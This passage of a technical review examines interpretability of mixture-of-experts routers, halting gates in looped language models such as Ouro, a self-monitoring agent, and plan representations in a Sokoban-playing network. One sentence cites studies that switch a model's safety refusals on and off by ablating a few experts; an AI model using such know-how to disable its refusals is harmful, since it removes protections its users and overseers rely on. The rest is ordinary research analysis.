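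Their other argument is that load balancing works against experts specialising in subjects. A small batch of text covers few subjects, yet the loss favours spreading its tokens across all the experts. Tokens from one subject then go to many experts, and each expert receives tokens from many subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite a supporting result that models lose their topic preferences when they balance the load within small slices of a batch. However, OLMoE's batches contain about 4 million tokens, enough to cover many subjects, so the argument applies to that model only if the load is balanced over something smaller than the batch. The argument also counts only against experts on subjects. An expert that took all the punctuation would have a coherent role and still get a steady supply of tokens from every document.

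### What eleven clusters can support

To compare the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues used the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as stand-ins for micro-domains. They studied gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of the 32 experts in each layer, and OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 8 of 64. For each expert, they took the 20 latents that best predicted when the router selected it. A language model described each latent based on the texts that activated it most. The researchers then grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 latents fell into.

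A single coherent domain predicts 1 cluster, and complete separation predicts 20. If the latents fell at random into 50 equally large clusters, the expected number would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The averages were 11.3 for layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for layer 15 of OLMoE.

These numbers are strong evidence against experts that each cover one narrow topic. But a count of 1 is too strict a prediction for the domain hypothesis, because Lasy and colleagues define a domain as a group of similar micro-domains, and medicine could easily span several of the 50 clusters. An expert on a broad subject might have a count of 3 or 4, but a count of 11 is very unlikely.

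The gap between 11 and 16.6 is harder to interpret. Lasy and colleagues take it as a sign that experts keep some thematic coherence, but the figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. With uneven clusters, latents are more likely to fall in the same cluster by chance. If 5 clusters held 60% of the latents and the other 45 shared the rest equally, the figure expected by chance would be about 12. Randomly assigning the same latents to the experts and counting again would give a better baseline.

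The clusters also group latents by what their descriptions mean to a reader, a problem that no baseline can fix. Two latents that seem unrelated might need the same processing from the expert, a possibility that Lasy and colleagues raise but leave open. If so, an expert could have one coherent job that people have no name for, and the cluster count would not show it. So the test is good evidence against subject experts and much weaker evidence that an expert's contents have nothing in common.

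### How RouterInterp describes an expert

RouterInterp, the method that gives the paper its name, produces a written description of when an expert runs. It has three stages:

1. **Identify the latents.** An expert's routing margin is its logit minus the logit it has to beat to enter the top k. For each active latent, the method estimates how much the margin would drop without it, by multiplying the latent's strength by the effect of its direction on the margin. It favours latents that help mainly on tokens the expert actually receives, keeps 45 per expert, and never gives one latent to two experts.
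2. **Collect examples.** For each latent, it gathers passages where the latent is active and the expert runs, and passages where the latent is active but the expert does not run.
3. **Explain.** A language model reads these passages, grouped by latent, and writes one description.

The description of one randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b covers words for injuries ("bruised", "blister"), code and mathematical notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

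To score a description, a second language model reads it alongside 100 new passages with some tokens highlighted. In 15 passages the highlighted tokens went to the expert, and in the other 85 the expert never ran. The model judges whether any highlighted token fits the description. With precision P (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) and recall R (the share of the 15 that it finds), the score is

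F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Always answering "yes" gives a precision of 0.15, a recall of 1 and a baseline F1 of 0.26.

RouterInterp averages 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a simple table of the 100 tokens that most often go to each expert. A language model that summarises common word pairs, without an SAE, reaches 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b. About 60% of the gain over the token table on that model can therefore be achieved without the SAE, although Lasy and colleagues credit the SAE for the improvement.

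Much of the routing remains unexplained. On gpt-oss-20b, the average precision is 0.47 and the average recall is 0.64. That corresponds to finding about 10 of the 15 passages that used the expert and wrongly flagging about 11 of the 85 that didn't.

We can get some idea of where the information is lost by comparing the descriptions with linear probes that predict the routing of single tokens directly from the SAE's latents:

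| Layer of gpt-oss-20b | Probe on SAE latents (F1) | RouterInterp description (F1) | Token table (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The probes and the descriptions are tested on different tasks, so a gap between them within a row means little by itself. Across rows, though, the latents predict routing best in layers 12 and 20, the same two layers where the written descriptions do worst. With only five layers this could be chance, but we would also expect it if routing in some layers depended on features that are easy to decode but hard to put into words.

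Routing also depends on many features at once. In layer 12, a probe given only the strongest latent on each token scores 0.19, one given 16 scores 0.43, and one given all 128 scores 0.73. A short description that names a few concepts is bound to miss much of what routing depends on. Lengthening the description helps less and less. Going from 25 latents to 45 adds about 90 tokens but raises the score by only 0.03.

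Some experts matter for particular behaviours. Lasy and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its coding ability, or switched safety refusals on and off by ablating a few experts. They argue that such results show that an expert contributes to a behaviour, not that the behaviour is its only function.

### Interpreting the experts themselves

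Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, are more optimistic, because they looked at what experts contribute as well as which tokens reach them. They first probed single neurons for 58 concepts in 12 models. One neuron inside an expert was often enough to detect a concept almost perfectly, while detection in ordinary feed-forward layers usually took several. The advantage grew as models ran a smaller fraction of their experts. Part of it may come from the router, since Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, which excluded many confusing cases.

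Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each expert, they found the 20 passages where it added the largest vectors to the residual stream, and a language model wrote a label based on them. The labels are narrow. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in a Qwen model responds to the administrative geography of Iran. They conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than broad subjects.

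Most of the labels scored above 0.8, but on an easier test than RouterInterp's. Half of the passages were positive, so answering "yes" every time gives 0.67, and the positives came from the expert's strongest activations. When Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method with their own scoring, it got 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, where 19% of the descriptions scored zero because they were too narrow. Both sets of results make sense if an expert has one conspicuous use and many less common ones, because a label based on the conspicuous use can be accurate but uninformative about a typical token.

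Herbst and colleagues also tested whether labels predict behaviour on new sentences. For an expert labelled as completing idioms, they might use "the elephant in the room", expecting the expert to run at "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert ranked among the top eight contributors to the target word, but this shows little more than that the expert ran, since OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer. The labels do predict when an expert runs, because the router selected the expert only 20% of the time on sentences written for other experts, compared with 12.5% under random selection. Measuring contributions is still weaker evidence than removing the expert and checking whether "room" becomes less likely.

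*Beyond Routing* (2026) reports that in image models, too, inferring what experts represent from routing statistics alone gives systematically wrong answers.

Designing a network to be easier to interpret helps only somewhat. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses very simple experts that each write along a single direction, and finds that 15% of them are clear specialists in one category, such as time, geography or finance. Changing the training objective can help more. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training did not reward readable routing, and routing stayed diffuse with or without load balancing. An added loss term that encouraged sending each task to its own expert produced a clear match between tasks and experts, with similar accuracy.

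### How training ties a router to its experts

Ahrac and colleagues offer an account, without reference to meaning, of how an expert acquires its tokens. When a token with activation h goes to expert i, the language-model loss changes the router's row rᵢ and each row of the expert's input weights by some multiple of h, which can vary by row. Experts that did not run get no update from that token. Over time, the router's row and the expert's input weights both accumulate weighted sums of the activations of tokens the expert has processed, which they call geometric coupling. If this is right, accidents early in training may partly determine which micro-domains end up in the same expert.

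In three large models, a higher router logit went with a stronger response from the neurons inside the chosen expert, as predicted. A further experiment on OLMoE kept the choice of experts fixed and removed the router's direction from the chosen experts' inputs, one layer at a time. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction taken from the same experts' weights. The experts therefore use information that the router uses to select them.

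A further experiment replaced the learned router with a running average, for each expert, of the activations that expert had received. Each token went to the experts whose averages were closest in direction to its own activation, with a bias to balance the load. In a model with a billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose from 15.01 to 15.40. So in a small model, averages of past activations can replace a learned router with little loss in prediction quality. Predictions worsened most on rare tokens and on tokens near the boundary between experts.

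An expert can still receive unrelated tokens, because an average can combine several unrelated feature directions, as the row for injuries and electronics did, and a token needs only one of them to score well.

Ahrac and colleagues also argue that the load-balancing loss damages the coupling, because it updates every row on every token. They trained two models that differed only in how they balanced the load. The average cosine similarity between rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss and 0.13 to 0.32 with the bias method. They infer that the loss leaves the router with less information to tell experts apart.

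I don't think this follows. A component shared by all the rows adds the same amount to every logit, so it changes neither the softmax nor the choice of the top k. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick show, in a simplified setting, that load balancing favours rows with the same component along the direction that all tokens share. The two models also had nearly the same perplexity, 15.09 and 15.01. A fairer comparison would subtract the average row before measuring similarity.

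An expert's identity may help decompose activations even if nobody can name what the expert covers. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Google's Gemma 4 its own dictionary of 512 features and used only the dictionaries of the experts that ran. These dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs. A control with the same total number of features, organised by each expert's rank in the router's ordering instead of its identity, explained 48.1%. When they shuffled which dictionary went with which expert from one text to the next, the explained variance fell to 38.7%.

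Some of this advantage comes from the architecture. Each expert can write to at most 704 of the stream's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert ran already narrows down the possible outputs. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much of the advantage this explains, and they have not tested whether the features mean anything to people or affect the model's behaviour. Their result shows that the router's divisions are useful for compression, but not that they are interpretable.

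### Readable paths and apparently arbitrary choices

A token's whole path through a network may be more informative than a single routing decision. Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025), in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, built networks with no fixed order of layers. At each step, a linear router sends every token, or every patch of an image, to one or two modules from a shared pool. Some modules do nothing, which lets a token skip a step. A token's path is the list of modules it visits.

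Many of the paths were easy to interpret. In an image model, patches along the outline of an object tended to follow the same path, and one rare path contained patches showing brass instruments. In a language model, common paths contained forms of the verb "to be" or full stops. An untrained image model also sorted patches into groups, but by superficial similarity, so the more meaningful groups came from training. Rare paths in the language model were harder to interpret because they often contained ordinary words with no obvious theme. Cowsik and colleagues guess that the surrounding context explains these groupings.

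The amount of computation used for each input was also partly interpretable. The image model used the least on plain backgrounds and the most on pictures full of edges. The language model used about the same amount on most documents. The few that got much less contained things like HTML code, lists of links, bibliographies or scripts it had not learned.

A caption in the paper by Cowsik and colleagues describes skipping decisions as arbitrary, but the evidence is about reuse, where a token passes through the same module more than once. Two image models tended to reuse modules on the same pictures, while two language models showed no agreement across documents, and Cowsik and colleagues conclude that reuse in language models is most likely random. Disagreement between two models is weak evidence of randomness, because each could follow its own consistent rule, and only one of these two had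 learned to skip. A more direct test would train a probe on one model's activations and check whether it predicts that model's reuse on new documents.

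## Gates that decide when to stop computing

A halting gate sets how many times the same part of a network runs, whereas a router selects which part processes a token. The gate outputs one number per round, which its designers usually describe as a judgement of whether the input needs more computation. Establishing what the number tracks after training is harder, partly because the gate helps shape the states it reads.

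### One block, applied repeatedly

An ordinary transformer passes each token's vector through a stack of different layers. A looped transformer has a shorter stack, called the block, and runs it several times with the same weights. If h₀ is the embedded input and F is the block, then

h₁ = F(h₀), h₂ = F(h₁), …, h_T = F(h_{T−1})

Extra loops add computation without adding weights. All the loops share one output layer, so the model can make a prediction after any of them. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, point out that this makes the intermediate states easier to read than those of an ordinary transformer, where the logit lens applies the output layer to states that layer never received in training. Some other models feed a vector back in as if it were a token, and one game-playing network learned to take extra time without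 a gate.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of looped language models with 1.4 or 2.6 billion weights and four loops. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the smaller base model scores 41% after one loop, 60% after two, and 67% after three or four, but 64% after eight. Most of the improvement comes from the first two loops, so stopping early on some inputs could save a lot of computation.

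After loop t, the halting gate reads the state and computes

λ_t = σ(w·h_t + b)

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This is the conditional exit probability, the probability of stopping after loop t given that the model has got that far. The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is then

q_t = λ_t(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_{t−1})

except that the last loop takes whatever probability is left. With three loops and exit probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, this gives:

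| Loop | Probability of reaching it | Conditional exit probability | Probability of exiting there | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 1 |

Ouro exits at the first loop where the running total reaches a threshold that the user picks, rather than drawing an exit at random from this distribution. With a threshold of 0.5, the model in the table exits at loop 2, and with 0.7 it exits at loop 3.

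*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) traces the idea to adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016. Graves added a halting unit to a recurrent network, stopped the network once the total halting probability came close to 1, and penalized each extra step with a "ponder cost". PonderNet (2021) introduced the conditional probabilities above and a preferred distribution over exits. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that adaptive computation time blends the states from several steps while Ouro's rule selects one of them, a difference that affects later experiments.

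### How the gate shapes the states it reads

The usual training loss for a looped model with a gate is

L = q₁ℓ₁ + q₂ℓ₂ + … + q_Tℓ_T + β·KL(q‖π)

Here ℓ_t is the prediction loss after loop t. The last term measures how far the exit distribution q is from a fixed prior π, and β sets the weight of that term. Ouro uses a uniform prior over loops.

Suppose the prediction losses in the three-loop example are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The first part of L is then 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.16. Training can reduce this sum by improving the predictions. Each q_t scales how much that loop's errors count, so an error after loop 1 counts half as much as one after loop 2.

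Training can also change the gate. Raising λ₁ by a small amount ε moves probability to loop 1 from the later loops, and changes the loss by

ε × (2.0 − (0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.9)) = 1.05ε

This is an increase, so training lowers λ₁. The first prediction then gets a weaker training signal and falls further behind the others, so training lowers λ₁ again. The first state still receives some training, because the block computes the later states from it, but the prediction at loop 1 contributes less and less to that training. Zhu and colleagues report that without the prior term, this process moves nearly all the probability to the last loop.

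The gate therefore both selects an exit and determines how strongly training improves the prediction at each exit. Suppose a researcher finds that λ₁ is high on inputs where the first prediction is accurate. The gate may be detecting easy inputs. But a high λ₁ also means that training put more weight on the first prediction for those inputs, which could be why it is accurate.

The outcome also depends on β. *CHASE* (2026) reports that in another looped model, the exit distribution can collapse if β is too small and is constrained too much if β is too large. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) trained small copies of Ouro with β fixed at 0.1. These models did their computation in the first loop and left the state almost unchanged after that. The researchers had to start with a weak prior term and strengthen it gradually.

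Ouro's training adds a second stage that avoids the circularity, by freezing the rest of the model and training only the gate. The gate's target probability of continuing is

σ(50 × (I − 0.005))

where I is the amount by which the loop just completed lowered the prediction loss, or zero if it did not. So the target concerns whether the last loop helped, and the gate's designers are relying on that to indicate whether the next one will. Since I is never negative, the target also never falls below σ(−0.25), which is about 0.44. A gate that fitted its targets perfectly would give an exit probability of at most 0.56, even on a token where the last loop achieved nothing. Zhu and colleagues describe a target near 0 as the signal to exit, but their published settings cannot produce one. A gate output of 0.5 looks like indecision, but it is close to the strongest stop signal that this stage teaches.

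### Training the states without a gate

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, by Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, separates the gate's two jobs by taking it out of training. In fixed-prior training, the loss is simply

L = π₁ℓ₁ + π₂ℓ₂ + … + π_Tℓ_T

with the same weights for every input. With six loops, the uniform version gives each loop a sixth of the weight. Their best geometric version gives the first loop 30%, the next four 21%, 15%, 10% and 7%, and the last loop the remaining 17%. Nothing in this training teaches the model when to stop. Afterwards, the researchers add a simple rule that reads only the model's predictions, such as stopping once the gap between the two highest-scoring answers (the margin) is large enough.

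The task was to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with up to ten operations. The number of operations provides a known scale of difficulty, and the researchers did not give the model the expression's length as a separate input, which would have been a shortcut. The models had four layers and up to six loops. This table gives the average number of loops they needed to reach three levels of accuracy, over three training runs:

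| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed geometric weights | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate, geometric prior | Gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Two-layer gate, geometric prior | Gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Fixed uniform weights | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | Not reached |
| Linear gate, uniform prior | Gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | Not reached |
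| Two-layer gate, uniform prior | Gate | 4.30 | Not reached | Not reached |

The comparison gave the gates an advantage, because Popescu and colleagues picked the best β for each kind of gate but used the same simple rule throughout for the fixed-weight models. They write that a more powerful gate improved the results, but the improvement is hard to see in these averages.

Two further experiments traced the problem to the states of the gate-trained models. The first used forced exits, which ignore every stopping rule and record the model's accuracy after each loop. The fixed-weight models made useful predictions early, even on hard expressions, while the early predictions of the gate-trained models were often worse. One gate-trained model with the geometric prior reached only 76.1% accuracy after all six loops, compared with 100% for a fixed-weight model, a difference that no stopping rule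 could make up. The gates had learned to put more probability on later loops for harder expressions, but the states at those loops were not accurate enough for this to help.

In the second experiment, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates to their states. The new gates came close to full accuracy with far fewer loops on states from fixed-weight training, but did only about as well as the original gates on states from joint training. Because the new gates were of the same kind in both cases, this difference is good evidence that the states are the main problem.

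Joint training is not always this harmful. On a second task, judging whether a string of up to 40 bits has an odd or even number of ones, both kinds of gate with a uniform prior matched the 99.6% accuracy of fixed-weight training, but used more loops (1.77 for the linear gate and 2.37 for the two-layer gate, compared with 1.30).

The simple rules worked because the predictions already contained a good stopping signal. In the fixed-weight models with uniform weights, prediction uncertainty rose with the number of operations (a rank correlation of 1.00). How far the state moved in each loop was a much less reliable guide, with a correlation of 0.35 that varied widely between runs. The loss had no term for difficulty, but when a model has to predict well after every loop, its predictions tend to stay uncertain for longer on hard expressions. Because the output layer already expresses that uncertainty,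 the new gates had little left to learn.

### What Ouro's gate learned

Nobody outside a large laboratory can easily retrain Ouro with fixed weights, so Popescu and colleagues took the two released base models as they were and compared stopping rules. They used six benchmarks, which gave twelve comparisons between the gate and the best simple rule. The simple rule won on both accuracy and number of loops in three. The gate was at least as accurate with fewer loops in another three, and the other six involved a trade-off. For example:

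| Model and benchmark | Gate | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, HellaSwag | 72.8% with 3.94 loops | 72.9% with 3.13 loops |
| Ouro-1.4B, ARC-Challenge | 59.8% with 2.65 loops | 59.5% with 3.12 loops |
| Ouro-2.6B, MMLU | 74.4% with 3.33 loops | 74.7% with 3.30 loops |
| Ouro-2.6B, OpenBookQA | 43.4% with 3.78 loops | 41.6% with 2.63 loops |

In this comparison, the gate and the simple rules performed about equally well, though the simple rules had the advantage that there were several to pick from. In Zhu and colleagues' own test on MMLU, the gate did better at every level of computation, but a rule that stops when the state has nearly stopped changing came within one or two points at moderate depths.

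Whether the gate or a probe saves more loops can also depend on how the experimenter sets the thresholds. Pagadala trained a probe on Ouro-1.4B to predict whether the current answer would change in the remaining loops. When the thresholds only had to keep the estimated accuracy loss within one percentage point, the gate saved 2.2 percentage points more of the loops than the probe, although five of the six chosen settings exceeded that limit on new questions. When a statistical upper bound on the loss also had to stay below one point, the probe saved 5.3 points more than the gate.

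Under the stricter rule, the probe had no demonstrated advantage over an untrained rule that stops when the answer probabilities change little between loops (a difference of 0.1 points, 95% interval −0.4 to 0.7). The probe's inputs included the model's confidence and the gate's output, so combining these signals added little or nothing to what the predictions already showed. The probe lost 3.26 points of accuracy on a benchmark that Pagadala had kept out of its development, while the gate stayed within the limit there.

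These results are compatible with Ouro's gate having learned to measure confidence, but they do not establish it. Two rules can have the same accuracy and average depth while stopping early on different inputs, so we would have to compare their decisions input by input. A gate that uses very little information about individual inputs can also score well if it stops at a depth that works for nearly all of them.

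Mishra and colleagues found signs of this in four Ouro models. Most tokens exited at loop 2 or loop 3, depending on the threshold, and almost none exited at loop 1. Most tokens also exited at the same loop as the token before them. The researchers attribute this to the prior term, which the loss applies to every token separately. With a uniform prior over four loops, a token that is certain to exit at loop 1 incurs a penalty of β × ln 4, or about 1.39β, no matter how easy the token is.

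They fix this by applying the term to the average exit distribution over a batch. If a quarter of the tokens exit with certainty at each of four loops, the average is uniform and the penalty is zero. Small models trained this way had confident exits at a wide range of depths. In the few samples that Mishra and colleagues inspected, the tokens that exited early were easy ones, such as commas and spaces. The second stage of Ouro's training might also contribute to the uniform behaviour, because the targets in that stage never strongly favour stopping.

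There is also little evidence that Ouro's loops track how difficult a problem is by human standards. Olszowiec and colleagues studied eight looped models on the easiest and hardest levels of a mathematics benchmark. In every model, the number of times the top-ranked word changed between loops differed by less than 0.08 per token between the two levels. This may be because even the solution to a hard problem consists mostly of easily predicted words. In six of the eight models, including all four Ouro models, 76–89% of the answer tokens had their final top-ranked word after the first loop. In runs of six loops, Ouro's gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after that point.

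Between 73% and 88% of the total change in the predicted probabilities came after the top word had settled, so the delay does not prove that the gate is wasteful. Rules based on the movement of the state also have problems. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that looped models often settle into a repeating path, after which further loops change little. But by Olszowiec and colleagues' measure, the states settled for 93–96% of tokens in Ouro-2.6B and only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B.

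The released code runs all four loops for every token and uses the halting gate only to select which loop's state to read the prediction from. It runs every loop because when a later token reaches loop 3, its attention layers need the vectors that earlier tokens produced in loop 3, and those would be missing if an earlier token had stopped at loop 2. Mishra and colleagues replaced the missing vectors with the last ones the earlier token had produced, which cut computation by up to 30% with about the same performance.

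### Exchanging stopping patterns between inputs

A direct way to test whether a gate's decisions suit individual inputs is to give each input the decisions made for another. Arrabal-Campos, Montoya and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where Cognition Lives* with small transformers that had to combine sequences of permutations of five objects. Their models have a PonderNet-style gate, but the output layer receives an average of the states from all steps, weighted by the exit distribution.

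Most of the gate's measured advantage over forcing the same number of steps on every input came from a mismatch in the comparison. The gate scored 0.430 higher in weighted accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.383 of that difference arose because the output layer had learned to read only blends of states and the forced runs gave it a single state. Forced exits are a fairer test in Popescu and colleagues' models, because training there included a prediction from each loop's state.

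Arrabal-Campos and colleagues then kept the blending but gave each input the exit distribution of a different input, which lowered the score by 0.0011. Replacing the learned distributions with a flat blend of the same average depth lowered it by 0.267. The gate had learned a useful general pattern of weights over steps, but almost nothing useful about which inputs need more computation.

The exchange shifted the expected number of steps by 1.44 on average, so the distributions did differ between inputs. A researcher who trained probes to explain those differences might have found properties that predict them well, even though the differences barely affected performance. The result may not hold for gates that select a single state, as Ouro's does, but the same exchange would be easy to run on them.

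### An agent with a built-in metacognition module

In the systems so far, the designers at least tied the gate's output to an action. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, studied an agent whose designer gave names to several internal signals and left it to training to find a use for them. The agent lives in a small circular world where it gains reward by eating food and loses reward when a predator catches it. Three recurrent cells, one fast, one medium and one slow, process what it observes. A metacognition module reads all three and produces, among other signals:

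- a confidence between 0 and 1;
- an attention allocation, which consists of three weights that set how much each cell contributes to a shared workspace;
- a surprise signal, which is the error in the module's own prediction of the cells' next states.

The agent receives these signals back as extra inputs. It has two further modules, one that predicts its future internal states and one that adjusts how much it values later rewards.

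After training, the confidence and attention signals were nearly constant. In one run Xie examined in detail, confidence averaged 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.002 over 10,000 steps. Across 20 runs, the largest standard deviation was about 0.005. The attention weights were almost as steady and did not shift when the agent ate, entered danger or died. In the run examined in detail, surprise rose to a plateau within about 200 steps and then did not change even when the agent died.

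Xie also changed the confidence signal by 0.5, roughly 200 times its typical standard deviation, and the agent's action probabilities diverged by less than 0.00001 on average. This test reran only the final decision layer, so it could miss an influence that builds up through the recurrent cells over later steps. That limitation matters little here, because a signal that hardly varies gives the agent little information, even over many steps.

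The agent's performance is consistent with this. In the standard world, it ate 0.75 items of food per death with the modules and 0.74 without them. A version with modules trained on random targets ate 0.85. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Xie then rewired the agent so that its behaviour had to depend on the signals. Low confidence increased exploration, surprise triggered communication between the cells, and the predictions of future states went straight to the decision layer. In a harder, changing world with 50,000 training steps, the results were:

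| Agent | Food per death |
|---|---|
| Modules attached as extra inputs | 0.90 |
| Modules rewired into decisions | 1.08 |
| No modules | 1.03 |
| No modules, but larger recurrent cells | 1.18 |

The rewired agent did better than the original (p = 0.06), but not clearly better than an agent with no modules, and a larger agent without modules had the highest average. Xie concludes that self-monitoring signals should sit on the path to a decision. This placement ensures that the signals have an effect, but not that they carry the intended information. If confidence stayed at 0.47 in the rewired agent, for example, the formula would only multiply exploration by a constant 1.03.

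### Names that designers give to outputs

Xie named the signal "confidence" in the hope that it would come to have that meaning. The metacognition module's own loss measured only the error in its predictions of the cells' states, so it did not reward the confidence output for being higher when the agent was about to act well. The output could acquire that meaning only if such a signal helped the rest of the agent, which could already get the same information from its observations.

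An output can be called "confidence" if it is higher when the network is more likely to be right, and the network uses it as confidence if changing it alters behaviour in the appropriate way. Both properties can be measured, but a label on a diagram doesn't establish either. The label "halting gate" is more reliable because the designers also fixed what the gate's output does, though even "halting" is misleading in Ouro's released code.

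A linear gate such as Ouro's depends only on w·h, so we know exactly which direction in the state matters, but not which properties of the input or the computation move the state along it. A useful probe would compare tokens at the same loop and include cases that distinguish between the leading explanations, such as tokens where the model is already confident but the last loop still lowered the loss. Swapping exit distributions between tokens would then show whether the differences the probe explains affect the model's performance.

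## A Sokoban-playing network that takes extra time to plan

A network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan a route in advance and to delay its first pushes while the route is incomplete. Its designers had given it no halting gate, no planner and no signal for how hard a puzzle is. Researchers have since traced much of this planning to individual numbers in the network's state.

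### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. The player can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels used here have four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 board with walls around the edge.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. The standard version has three recurrent layers, which carry their states over from one move to the next. Each state is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. One of those numbers taken across the whole board is called a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. (Each layer also has a second grid of the same size, the cell state.)

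The layers update their states with convolution kernels, which are 3×3 grids of weights applied identically across the board. A square's new value depends mainly on the old values at that square and its eight neighbours. The three layers run three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. A small final network then converts the last layer's state into up, down, left or right.

The network is trained with model-free reinforcement learning. It plays many levels, and an algorithm makes moves more likely if they led to more reward than expected. No component is built to predict what a move will do to the board or to search through possible moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the most closely studied copy, which has 1.29 million weights, for about 2 billion moves. The reward is −0.1 for each move,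 1 for putting a box on a target, and 10 for finishing the level.

In Guez and colleagues' tests, the DRC solved 99% of the easiest set of levels, compared with 56–84% for three networks whose layout imitates a planning algorithm. It also did better with extra time. Researchers test this by showing the network the first board repeatedly and ignoring its moves, which gives it more computation but no new information. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) that feeding in the first observation ten times raises the solve rate by 4.7%. Their detailed results show the same gain in percentage points from six extra steps on medium levels (76.6% to 81.3%), and a larger one on hard levels (42.8% to 49.7%).

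### Reading a plan from the state

To find out what the network computes in that time, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) first had to guess what form a plan would take. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they guessed that it would be a map with two labels for every square. One label gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other gives the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later in the level, so a probe that gives them is predicting behaviour.

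Each of their linear probes read only the 32 cell-state numbers at one square. Averaging the F1 scores for the five answers, so that the very common "never" does not dominate, gives:

| What the probe reads | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The same square of the raw board | 0.23 | 0.25 |

The raw-board baseline is weak because a single square of the picture shows nothing of its surroundings, while the network's state at that square already combines information from elsewhere on the board. When the probes could read a 3×3 patch, the baseline rose to 0.46 and 0.52, but the network's best scores rose only to 0.90 and 0.95. The network therefore seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. An untrained network would have been a stricter control.

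Bush and colleagues also tested the more obvious idea, that the network's plan is a list of moves. They trained probes on a layer's entire state to predict the agent's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes but did only slightly better than a baseline given the raw board. A researcher who ran only this test might have concluded that the network had no plan.

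Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained similar probes on hard levels and got F1 scores of 86.4% for boxes and 72.3% for the agent. The box probe correctly predicted about 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

The plan also improves with more computation. When Bush and colleagues gave the network five extra steps, or 15 ticks, the F1 scores rose over those ticks. F1 measures agreement with what the agent later does, so it would also rise if the network were settling on a bad route. The higher solve rate is better evidence that the plans themselves improve, as is a finding in the 2024 paper. On levels that the network solves only with extra time, it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it doesn't get that time.

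### Changing the plan

Both groups then intervened to check whether the network uses this plan. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to the state along the short route, and its vector for the direction of travel at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random directions |
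|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 28–34% |
| Box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4–32% |

These were simple levels, made from 25 designs of each type in eight orientations. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels. For a probe direction p and a state h, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) p/‖p‖²

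They also set the scores for the other answers to zero. With the box probe, the intervention changed the move as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. They justify this more lenient measure by noting that the network tended not to follow directions that would have trapped the box. With the agent probe, the two rates were 7.1% and 20.7%.

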